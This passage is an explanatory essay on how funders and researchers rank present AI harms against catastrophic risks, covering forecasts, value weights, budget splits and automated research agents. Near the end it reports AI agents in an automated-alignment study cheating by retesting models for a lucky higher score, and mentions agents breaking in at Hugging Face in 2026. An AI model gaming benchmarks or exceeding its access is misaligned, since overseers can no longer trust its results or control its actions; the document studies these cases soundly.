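This is a strong objection to treating 1% as a measurement when the truth could be one in a million. A 10,000-fold error would reverse almost any ranking. But the objection applies equally to the sceptics' 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI risk are too high, because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to join the field and because the forecasting and effective altruism communities overlap. The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress show that forecasters can also err in the other direction.

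In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, defends publishing the numbers. Like AI Impacts, he points out that people who debate policy already rely on forecasts, and he adds that they seldom state them. Stating the number makes it easier to challenge, but not more accurate.

Forecasts have also been useful for some events that looked unique. On the prediction site Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion, while some commentators still ruled it out. Those forecasters could draw on earlier wars and watch troops gather, and they learned the outcome within weeks, but people forecasting extinction have none of these advantages.

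Narayanan and Kapoor's case also contains a moral premise. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they give limits on openly released AI models as an example of such a restriction. Someone who thinks a state's first duty is to protect lives might accept everything they say about forecasting and still favour the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, so the foundation could use forecasts without contradicting their argument.

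A single probability may also hide how much a forecaster knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has one. But counting the three unseen sides, 4/6 of the sides could have stars, and someone who went by only the visible sides would put the probability at 1/3.

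A forecast of 25% could similarly come from an expert who is 25% certain of a catastrophe and 75% certain there won't be one. It could also come from an expert who is 0.1% certain of a catastrophe, 0.3% certain there won't be one, and has no idea about the remaining 99.6%, because 0.1% is a quarter of the 0.4% for which the expert has evidence. A funder might pay the first expert to reduce the risk and the second to study it. Lohn suspects that some of the public disagreement comes from this kind of loose wording, and asking his two questions could remove that part with little effort.

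### Whether the 2026 incidents changed anyone's priorities

The agent incidents of the summer of 2026 could have changed how people rank AI safety problems, but there is little documentation that they did. The UCL, Field and AI Impacts surveys took place before the incidents, and Cybernews polled its researchers only afterwards, so none of them compares the same people's rankings before and after.

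Individual statements don't show one either. Dario Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents was more specific than his earlier ones, but he had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing after the incidents, thought the possibility he described deserved study, though they still considered warnings of extinction sincere but wrong. Their concern about cyberattacks wasn't new. About five years earlier, Narayanan had told students that cascading failures could take down essentially the whole internet.

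The best before-and-after figures come from the Harvard event, but it took place in March 2026 and so provides no evidence about the incidents. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 61% kept the same estimate of existential risk after an hour of talk and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. In the audience as a whole, estimates of the risk and support for prioritizing it both rose, which mildly supports the view that the dispute is about facts. But the speaker, Nate Soares, had just argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, so some people may have felt pressure to agree,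 and the survey had no question about whether preventing extinction should take priority over addressing fraud or discrimination.

An alarming incident can also make people less worried. In the adversarial collaboration, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Someone who expects the break-in at Hugging Face to lead to better controls could reason the same way. The incident also does not answer METR's question, because OpenAI stopped the agents.

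### Agreed probabilities and different orders

The table shows how four funders with different values would rank discrimination, misuse and loss of control if the disputes about probability ended and they all accepted the invented figures used earlier, including a 1% chance of extinction from loss of control in ten years. The last column shows how high the probability of loss of control would have to be for each funder to rank it first.

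| What the funder values | Order at a probability of 1% | Loss of control comes first above |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today, with equal weights | Misuse, discrimination, loss of control | 1.6% |
| The same, but discrimination counts 1.5 times because it is unjust | Discrimination, misuse, loss of control | 1.9% |
| Future people too (100 trillion lives) | Loss of control, misuse, discrimination | One in 800,000 |
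| People alive today, with a strong dislike of grants that achieve nothing | Discrimination, misuse, loss of control | No probability |

The four funders rank the problems in three different orders, given the same facts. The collaboration's forecasts show which of these rankings new evidence could change. The concerned group's forecast of 20% by 2100 is a little under 3% per decade if spread evenly, and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 0.016%. The first two funders would rank loss of control first if they accepted the concerned group's forecast and last if they accepted the sceptics', so the factual dispute decides their ranking. The third would rank it first on either forecast.

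The fourth funder would not rank the catastrophic risk first even if the catastrophe were certain, because the grant would still almost certainly achieve nothing. Evidence about tractability could change this funder's mind. If the probability of catastrophe were 1%, the grant would have to remove a little over 1% of the risk for the funder to rank it first.

The argument that the dispute is factual therefore holds only for some levels of risk. If good evidence put the risk at 3% per decade, the first three funders would agree on what comes first, despite their different values. If it put the risk at 0.1%, the third would still disagree with the other two, and more forecasting would not resolve the disagreement.

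In a newsletter published by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, a doctoral researcher explained why such thresholds matter. The researcher wrote that people care about the probability of doom only in relation to particular decisions, and that many would accept larger sacrifices if they thought it was higher. A foundation that knows its threshold can tell whether another forecast is worth paying for.

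### How much evidence is enough

Values also affect what people accept as fact. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough. He said this depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, people rightly demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

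Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to restrict a powerful AI model, and the restriction would prevent a catastrophe if one were coming. If ignoring a real danger is *r* times as bad as a needless restriction, the regulator should act once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1 / (1 + *r*). With *r* at 99, the threshold is 1%, and the collaboration's two groups would give opposite advice. With *r* at 999, the threshold is 0.1%, and even the sceptics' 0.12% would justify the restriction. With *r* at 3, the threshold is 25%, and neither group's forecast would justify it.

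Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. This is good advice for people who make forecasts for funders, but it doesn't keep values out of their work entirely, because they still have to decide when to stop looking for evidence and which data to trust.

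Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that such decisions begin as early as when researchers classify their evidence. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as cancer makes people less likely to be exposed to a dangerous chemical, but makes industry more likely to pay for needless regulation. Someone evaluating an AI model faces a similar choice when a transcript might show either deception or a muddled answer. Counting doubtful transcripts as deception raises the reported rate of deception, which forecasters then treat as a fact.

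The same problem arises with present harms. An auditor who finds that the welfare office's software refuses one group of applicants more often has to decide how sure to be that this isn't chance before calling it discrimination. A stricter standard makes a false accusation against the office less likely, but makes it more likely that real discrimination goes unreported. People who demand near-certainty about deceptive models but accept a suggestive pattern in welfare data, or the reverse, have given one kind of harm more weight before anyone calculates a score. Evaluators and auditors can reduce this effect by reporting doubtful cases separately, so that readers can apply their own standard.

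### Sorting the questions

Experts sometimes disagree only because they have misunderstood a definition or not thought their answer through. Saeri and colleagues call this artificial disagreement, and they used several rounds partly to reduce it. The genuine disagreement that remains can be about facts or values. Two panellists who understand "permanent authoritarian rule" in the same way may still disagree about how likely it is, which is a question of fact, or about how bad it would be, which is a question of values.

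The table sorts the main questions behind a ranking by what could settle them. "Evidence" means that the right facts would settle the question, though people won't always get those facts in time. The chance of extinction by 2100 is the clearest example.

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| How many applicants does the benefit software wrongly refuse, and what happens to them? | Evidence, from an audit |
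| Which abilities will AI systems have by 2030? | Evidence, within a few years |
| How likely is extinction from AI by 2100? | Evidence, but probably too late for the decision |
| How much would $10 million reduce each harm? | Evidence, which is weakest for catastrophes |
| How many wrongful refusals are as bad as one death? | A value choice |
| Do people who may never exist count, and do later harms count for less? | A value choice |
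| Does an unfair refusal matter beyond the welfare it costs? | A value choice |
| Is a tiny chance of preventing a vast harm worth as much as a certain smaller benefit? | A value choice |
| Is a harm large enough to count as a catastrophe? | Both: its size is a fact, the threshold is a choice |
| Is there enough evidence to restrict a model or call a system discriminatory? | Both: the strength of the evidence, and how bad each mistake would be |
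| Should a funder act on a danger that is plausible but hardly studied? | Both: what research could find out, and how much risk is acceptable while waiting |

Someone ranking the problems can split each of the last three questions into parts before asking anyone to answer it. If the question is whether to restrict a model, forecasters can estimate the probability that the model is dangerous, and economists can estimate the cost of a needless restriction. How much worse it would be to ignore a real danger depends partly on how many people it would kill, which forecasters can also estimate, and partly on how much weight to give each death, which forecasts can't settle.

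## Whether the two kinds of harm compete, and how effort can be divided

Funders who agree on the facts but not on values could avoid arguing over which problem comes first by funding work on both present harms and catastrophic risks. People who rank the problems assume that work on one takes money, people or attention away from another, since otherwise the order wouldn't matter. Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms make the same assumption. It is true for a foundation that has money for only one project, but not necessarily for the public, the research community or a government.

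### Attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts differed in content but not in tone. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

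The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

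This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about discrimination or false information. It doesn't show that budgets or researchers' time are unaffected, because a person can rate two problems 9 out of 10 but can't spend the same hour or dollar on both. The participants also weren't the people who set research budgets. The survey named the present harms before asking about them, so it couldn't detect whether people would otherwise have forgotten them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but doesn't settle how institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention are affected.

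The total amount of news coverage is closer to fixed. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish concern about AI from its salience. Many people tell pollsters they are concerned about AI, but only about half a percent of Americans in Gallup polls name it, or advancing computer technology, as the most important issue. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his warnings of extinction drew far more media attention than the agent break-ins of the summer. They don't give a count of articles, and the story that got less attention was about hacking rather than discrimination or fraud. Still, the contrast suggests that warnings of extinction can crowd out other AI risks in the news even if readers remain just as concerned about those risks.

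Companies' safety rules also give the two kinds of harm unequal attention. Leading AI developers have frameworks that set out when they will restrict a model. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) points out that these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most of them, though not Nvidia's or Cohere's, have no threshold for discrimination, so evidence of severe discrimination would usually not trigger their safeguards. Companies may deal with discrimination under other policies, so the omission doesn't prove that they neglect it in favor of catastrophic risks.

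Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into causal steps and question each one. For example, some critics say that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment, which then increased the worry. Even if the talk did attract money, critics would still have to show that the money set back work on present harms. A donor who gives to AI safety instead of malaria prevention takes nothing from audits of welfare software, but a donor who cancels a fairness programme to fund AI safety does reduce work on present harms. Settling whether the two compete for funding would require finding out what funders would otherwise have paid for.

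### People and methods

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly publish separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. About 45% used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms and 9.5% used both. They report that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual.

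Some of their other figures make the divide look less severe. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had used terms from both fields. This is hard to reconcile with the 83% unless that figure leaves out or reassigns the mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller also traced chains of co-authors and could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains between the fields, compared with 53% with random labels. So the fields are somewhat separate, but the links between them depend on a few well-connected people mostly because the whole network does.

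Work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks may compete less in the short run because they rely on different experts. If a funder announces a grant for deception tests, an expert in discrimination law can't start designing them next month. Competition is more likely over new researchers, when students choose a subject and departments decide whom to hire.

Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, because the conferences almost tripled in size. At the machine-learning and language-technology conferences, where safety researchers mostly publish, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025. Ethics research therefore didn't shrink as safety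 research grew, but paper counts can't show whether it would have grown faster without the competition.

Research on catastrophes may not be growing as fast as the number of "safety" papers. Silva and Oduro classified only 28 of 2,182 safety papers under control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability (how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) or alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended). Researchers can use all three against both catastrophic risks and ordinary failures.

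Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found similar breadth in a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers gathered by November 2023. The most common of their eight types of risk was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify inputs. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers on extinction. They conclude that AI safety extends ordinary engineering safety and should welcome people who don't share the concern about extinction. But they searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", which favours engineering papers. They also left out most preprints and online forums, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. Their review is better evidence of overlap between safety research and engineering than of overlap with research on discrimination.

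Safety and ethics research could share more methods than they do now. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability to audit systems for bias, and using methods for consulting affected people to decide which values an advanced system should follow. A tool that shows what a model bases its decisions on might reveal both that welfare software penalises certain neighbourhoods and that a chatbot is hiding its intentions. But in Silva and Oduro's collection, 38% of the safety papers and 2% of the ethics papers analyse the inside of models. Only 5% of the ethics papers and 0.4% of the safety papers use audits as evidence.

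A tool that helps with several problems can be the best use of money even if it isn't the best option for any one of them. In the invented example used earlier, $10 million saved 4,000 healthy life-years if spent on discrimination, 5,000 if spent on misuse and 3,200 if spent on loss of control. A tool that cost the same and did half as much good on each problem would save 6,100 in total. A funder who first picks the top problem and then looks for projects within it could easily miss this tool, so it is better to rank projects than problems.

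Methods can also conflict, so that a measure against one harm makes another worse however much money is available for both. Silva and Oduro cite studies in which filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models safer, harmed speakers of African American English. A funder should subtract that damage from the safety project's score instead of treating discrimination as a separate, lower-ranked item.

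### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

If present harms can cause a catastrophe, work on them is also work on catastrophic risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could end or permanently damage civilisation. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligent system with the wrong goals causes an abrupt disaster. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust over years, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

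Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040.

1. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, and insecure household devices give criminals a way to attack vital infrastructure.
2. Mass surveillance has weakened trust and free expression, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
3. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents.
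4. Financial markets crash, people riot, and false information hampers attempts to restore order.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The story involves no superintelligent system, and several of its elements are harms that already occur. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had earlier made the related argument that existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, a society that can't agree on basic facts may respond badly to a pandemic.

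Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. Most economies recovered from the pandemic, so it shows how fast a shock can spread but is weak evidence for a permanent collapse. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She argues that this complexity makes the account more realistic, and that researchers should develop warning indicators and computer simulations. That research is sensible, but until it produces results, estimates of the probability of the accumulative route are no better founded than those for the decisive one.

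A funder can add this route to the score for discrimination. The discrimination grant ranks behind misuse by 1,000 HLY. Since 320 billion HLY are at stake in human extinction, the grant would close that gap if it also lowered the chance of extinction by one in 320 million. It is easy to believe the grant has an effect that small, but impossible to measure it. The case for adding this route is stronger for some other present harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications, and in her scenario cyberattacks and public distrust matter more than unfair decisions about individuals.

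She concludes that researchers should give equal attention to how social risks compound and to how a superintelligent system might fail. The accumulative hypothesis is a good reason to give the first subject some attention, but it doesn't by itself justify an equal split. That would depend on how likely each route to catastrophe is and how far research could reduce the risk.

### A coalition built on resilience

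Narayanan and Kapoor look for measures that people can support without agreeing about superintelligence. They argue for a broad coalition around resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. Although they reject the arguments for AI existential risk, they agree with effective altruists that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only one or two dollars per person a year. Even after Covid-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is because voters reward disaster relief more than preparation. They see a similar gap in cybersecurity. They also include slow damage, such as news outlets losing readers to chatbots, under Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative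 risk.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes resilience its overall approach to catastrophic risks and warns that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the institute, argues that restricting what companies may release burdens the makers of useful tools instead of the criminals who misuse them. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic and someone who distrusts all predictions of catastrophe can both support better vaccines, secure hospital computers and backup power.

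People who expect AI systems to improve themselves rapidly object that this programme assumes defenders will have time to adapt. A hospital that can restore its computers after a criminal attack may be helpless against a system far more capable than its staff. For them, resilience is useful but can't replace limits on building such systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor oppose those limits. The programme also does little for the applicant whom welfare software wrongly refused. It can unite people who worry about different large or systemic harms more easily than it can bring in people whose main concern is discrimination.

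Others object to broad coalitions in general. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the researcher Anton Leicht, who expects simplistic messages to take over such a movement and lead to "untractable or misguided proposals". But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the movement needs many more ordinary supporters and should give up some control over its message. One such alliance, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, has more than 50 member organisations. Its founders include a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter. The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its members can agree on these goals without deciding how much fairness to give up for safety, but they will have to decide once they divide a budget.

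### Dividing a budget

A funder can split money between two problems without ranking them, but whether that does the most good depends on how much good each extra dollar does as spending rises. Suppose the funder has $10 million and each extra dollar spent on a problem does as much good as the one before. If a dollar does even slightly more good on one problem, the funder would do the most good by spending everything there, so the ranking would decide the whole budget.

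Returns usually diminish, and a common assumption is that they are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. If the funder gives present harms a weight of 0.7 and catastrophic risks a weight of 0.3, and spends *x* million dollars on present harms, the total benefit is:

benefit = 0.7 × ln(*x*) + 0.3 × ln(10 − *x*)

The split is best when another dollar would do equal good on either problem. This happens when 0.7/*x* = 0.3/(10 − *x*), which gives *x* = 7. The funder should spend $7 million on present harms and $3 million on catastrophic risks.

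So dividing the money requires weights, just as ranking does. The 0.7 and 0.3 represent the good that each doubling of spending would do, so each combines all four factors in the scoring formula. A funder who splits the money equally because the weights are too controversial has in effect chosen weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

Mistakes about the weights matter less when returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic and the right weights are 0.7 and 0.3, an equal split does as much good as the best split of a budget about 8% smaller. With constant returns, an equal split would do only 71% as much good as the best choice, and putting everything into the wrong problem would do only 43%. People who can't agree on exact weights therefore lose little by compromising if returns are logarithmic.

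The best way to divide a grant budget also depends on what other funders spend. Suppose they already spend $20 million on present harms and $5 million on catastrophic risks. The new $10 million brings the total to $35 million, and the best overall split is $24.5 million to $10.5 million. The funder should then add $4.5 million to present harms and $5.5 million to catastrophic risks, even though it gives present harms the higher weight, so nobody could infer its weights from its grants alone. If the total were in the billions, $10 million would hardly change the returns, and a small funder would usually do best to give everything to whichever problem was furthest below its ideal share.

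### Dividing between moral views

A funder may also be unsure which ethical view is right. Suppose a funder is 90% confident in a view that counts only people alive today and weights discrimination by 1.5 because it is unjust, and 10% confident in a view that also counts 100 trillion future lives. In the invented example, discrimination scores 6,000 points under the first view, misuse 5,000 and loss of control 3,200. Under the second, loss of control scores 40 million points, misuse 5,000 and discrimination 4,000. The table shows how several proposals for handling this uncertainty would divide $10 million, assuming constant returns.

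| Rule | Discrimination | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, with points as a common unit | $0 | $10 million |
| Expected choiceworthiness, with both views on a scale from 0 to 1 | $10 million | $0 |
| Moral parliament, majority vote | $10 million | $0 |
| Moral parliament, money divided by seats | $9 million | $1 million |
| Worldview diversification, equal budgets | $5 million | $5 million |

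William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend maximising expected choiceworthiness in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours an option. The funder multiplies an option's score under each view by its confidence in that view and adds the results, much as one calculates expected harm. Discrimination gets 5,800 points and loss of control about 4 million. Loss of control would come first even if the funder's confidence in the second view were only one in 14,000, because the scores under that view are so large.

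That calculation assumes that a point means the same on both views. The funder could instead give the views equal influence by rescaling each one's scores so that its best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. Discrimination then scores 0.9 overall and loss of control 0.1, and loss of control comes first only if the funder's confidence in the second view exceeds 50%. But this threshold depends on which options are listed. Adding a project that achieves nothing, which would be the worst option on both views, lowers it to about 32%. The funder can't use facts about AI to decide whether to rescale, yet the choice moves the threshold from one in 14,000 to one in two.

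Nick Bostrom described the moral parliament in 2009, an idea he had developed with Ord. Each view sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the funder's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. A view gets no extra seats for assigning enormous value to an outcome, so it can't dominate by doing so. But the funder has to choose the parliament's rules. Under simple majority voting, a view with 90 of 100 delegates can ignore the other ten. Bostrom suggested that delegates should bargain as if an option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, which would give the minority something to trade. The funder can't use confidence in each view to decide whether a minority deserves that protection, because that is a question about fairness between moral views.

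Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, took a more practical approach, which Holden Karnofsky called worldview diversification in a 2016 essay. It means putting significant resources behind each worldview, or combination of values and factual beliefs, that the organisation finds highly plausible. Karnofsky's reasons included diminishing returns and the chance to learn about several fields. In 2018 he wrote that the organisation would probably recommend at least half of its available capital for work aimed at the long-term future.

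Someone still has to set these shares and decide what counts as a separate worldview. If a funder with equal budgets for present harms and catastrophic risks splits the people concerned with present harms into a welfare group and a justice group, and then divides the money into three equal shares, present harms receive two thirds of it instead of half. Splitting headings in a list of risks has a similar effect, but here the split moves money directly.

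Separate budgets can also leave both sides worse off than a shared one. Suppose two groups with different worldviews each have $5 million, and neither places any value on the other's top priority. Both consider a dollar spent on limiting concentrated power as good as 80 cents spent on their own top priority. If each group funds its own top priority, each gets $5 million worth of value. If they pool the $10 million and spend it on limiting concentrated power, each gets $8 million worth, although neither ranks that problem first.

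## How an AI system that ranks research problems acquires its weights

A foundation that can't settle its weights might ask a chatbot to "rank these AI safety problems by importance" and paste in a list that includes discrimination, fraud and loss of control. The chatbot's language model returns a ranking within seconds. Nobody has specified how many wrongful refusals are as bad as a death, but the ranking depends on an answer to that question.

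### From the request to the order

"Importance" could mean the harm a problem does now, the worst it could do, or the good another grant would achieve. The request doesn't specify which, so the model's ranking implicitly picks one. Adding "this year" to the request would probably move fraud up the ranking, and adding "irreversible" would probably move extinction up. Assigning the model a role may also change the order. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites studies in which giving a model a persona substantially changed the preferences it expressed, so a model assigned to advise a civil-rights charity might rank the same list differently from one assigned to advise a biosecurity fund. If the user doesn't supply a list, the model also chooses the headings, which can affect its ranking as they do a human panel's.

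A language model learns by predicting the next words in a vast collection of writing, and so picks up how often people discuss each problem and how alarmed they sound. The training text includes the surveys of AI researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgement and plausibly reflects an average of what people have written.

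A foundation could easily copy that 10% into a scoring formula, but the question has no time limit, so the ranking would depend on the period the foundation assumed. In the invented example used earlier, loss of control ranks last if the 10% covers a century (about 1% per decade) and first if it covers 30 years (about 3.4% per decade). The estimate also depends on the choice of model. The typical estimate was 7.0% among the cheapest models and 13.2% among the most expensive.

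Kauk also asked the models what would most likely cause such a catastrophe. Loss of control made up 88% of the answers and malicious use almost none, whereas researchers in the UCL and Cybernews surveys named misuse more often than misalignment. The questions were different, and misuse can be the most common worry without being the most likely cause of extinction. Still, a user who asks a model about extinction before asking it to rank safety problems has already raised the subject on which models favour loss of control.

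After this first stage, developers adjust the model through preference tuning. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the raters like balanced answers, a model may learn to put one present harm and one catastrophic risk near the top of any list. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) suggests that such tuning might instil strong preferences even where common-sense morality gives no obvious answer. One such case is how to weigh a wrongful refusal against a death, which the raters may never have considered.

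A system that proposes hundreds of projects and keeps the best also needs a score for choosing them. Predicted citations favour subjects that many researchers already work on, because those researchers do the citing. Predicted reviewer ratings reproduce past reviewers' preferences. Few papers at machine-learning conferences are about ethics, so a system trained on reviews from those conferences would have few examples of how reviewers judge work like the foundation's benefit audit, and none for work on a danger that nobody has described yet. Either kind of proposal could get a low score because it is unfamiliar.

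### Rewards for quick progress

Many automated systems use a more direct signal, the improvement on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026, gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them and read each other's results for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

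share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5, and so does one that raises another from 0.2 to 0.6. The formula ignores how much harm the behaviour does. This didn't matter in the study, because the agents worked on each behaviour separately and nobody used the scores to rank the behaviours. But a system that chose its own problems by this score would in effect give every benchmark gap the same weight.

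It would also rank problems with fast feedback higher. Suppose it has a week, and one problem allows a test every half hour while another needs two days per test. It gets 336 attempts at the first and three at the second. If each attempt has a 1% chance of an improvement on the first problem and a 20% chance on the second, it can expect about 3.4 improvements from the first and 0.6 from the second. It would rank the first higher even if the second caused a thousand times as much harm.

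Chen and colleagues used a model only if its old score on every safety benchmark was between 0.05 and 0.9, to leave room for measurable improvement. This is sensible in an experiment, but using the same rule to set priorities would exclude rare, disastrous behaviour. Chen and colleagues also note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify one, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

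A preference for measurable problems need not favour either present harms or catastrophic risks, because both include problems that are easy to test and problems that aren't. The left column of this table describes tests from the study. The right column lists two difficulties that Chen and colleagues mention, and adds the benefit applicant's complaint and the effects of surveillance.

| | Quick to score | Hard to score quickly |
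|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Gender bias in reference letters; revealing personal information | Whether a refused applicant got a fair explanation; what years of surveillance do to trust |
| Catastrophic risks | Power-seeking in text-based games; stating known falsehoods under pressure | Supervising systems more capable than people; failures that appear only in long tasks |

What a benchmark measures may also be far from the harm that made the problem important. Getting a model to write fairer reference letters won't restore benefits to people who lost them, and a small model that seeks less power in a game doesn't show that people could control a much more capable one. A system rewarded for benchmark gains could therefore rank discrimination or loss of control first and still neglect the parts of that problem that a funder cares about.

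Benchmark gains can also make a problem look easier than it is. Among 1,601 methods, a monitor detected 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them an agent had retested the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Even without cheating, the best of roughly 150 noisy results will tend to be an overestimate, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A prioritizer who used such results to estimate tractability would overrate the problems with the noisiest tests.

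### Who chooses the problems

In the August study, people chose all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues wanted safety concerns that were both widely studied and plausible in a deployed model. The ten include social bias and privacy violations, which are present harms, power-seeking and deception, which researchers usually connect with loss of control, and compliance with harmful requests, which is relevant to misuse of any scale. The two criteria still favour known problems over new ones.

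Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and gave each to a fresh run of the system as a starting point. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This doesn't show that agents can replace people in choosing which problems to work on, because the ideas were methods for reducing a behaviour that people had already selected. The experiment didn't test how agents would decide whether social bias or deception deserved the effort. The title of another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reflects this limit.

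People also set weights when they define success. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce all ten behaviours together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected any method that made one behaviour significantly worse, however much it improved the others. A method that nearly eliminated deception but significantly increased social bias would have failed, even if a funder would have welcomed that trade-off.

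Earlier projects followed the same division of labour. The system described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) worked on problems including flattery of users, political bias and attacks that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic also had agents work on a single open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) motivates this problem with the question of what people will do once models are smarter than they are. People chose the problem before the agents started, and their choice reflects a concern with future loss of control.

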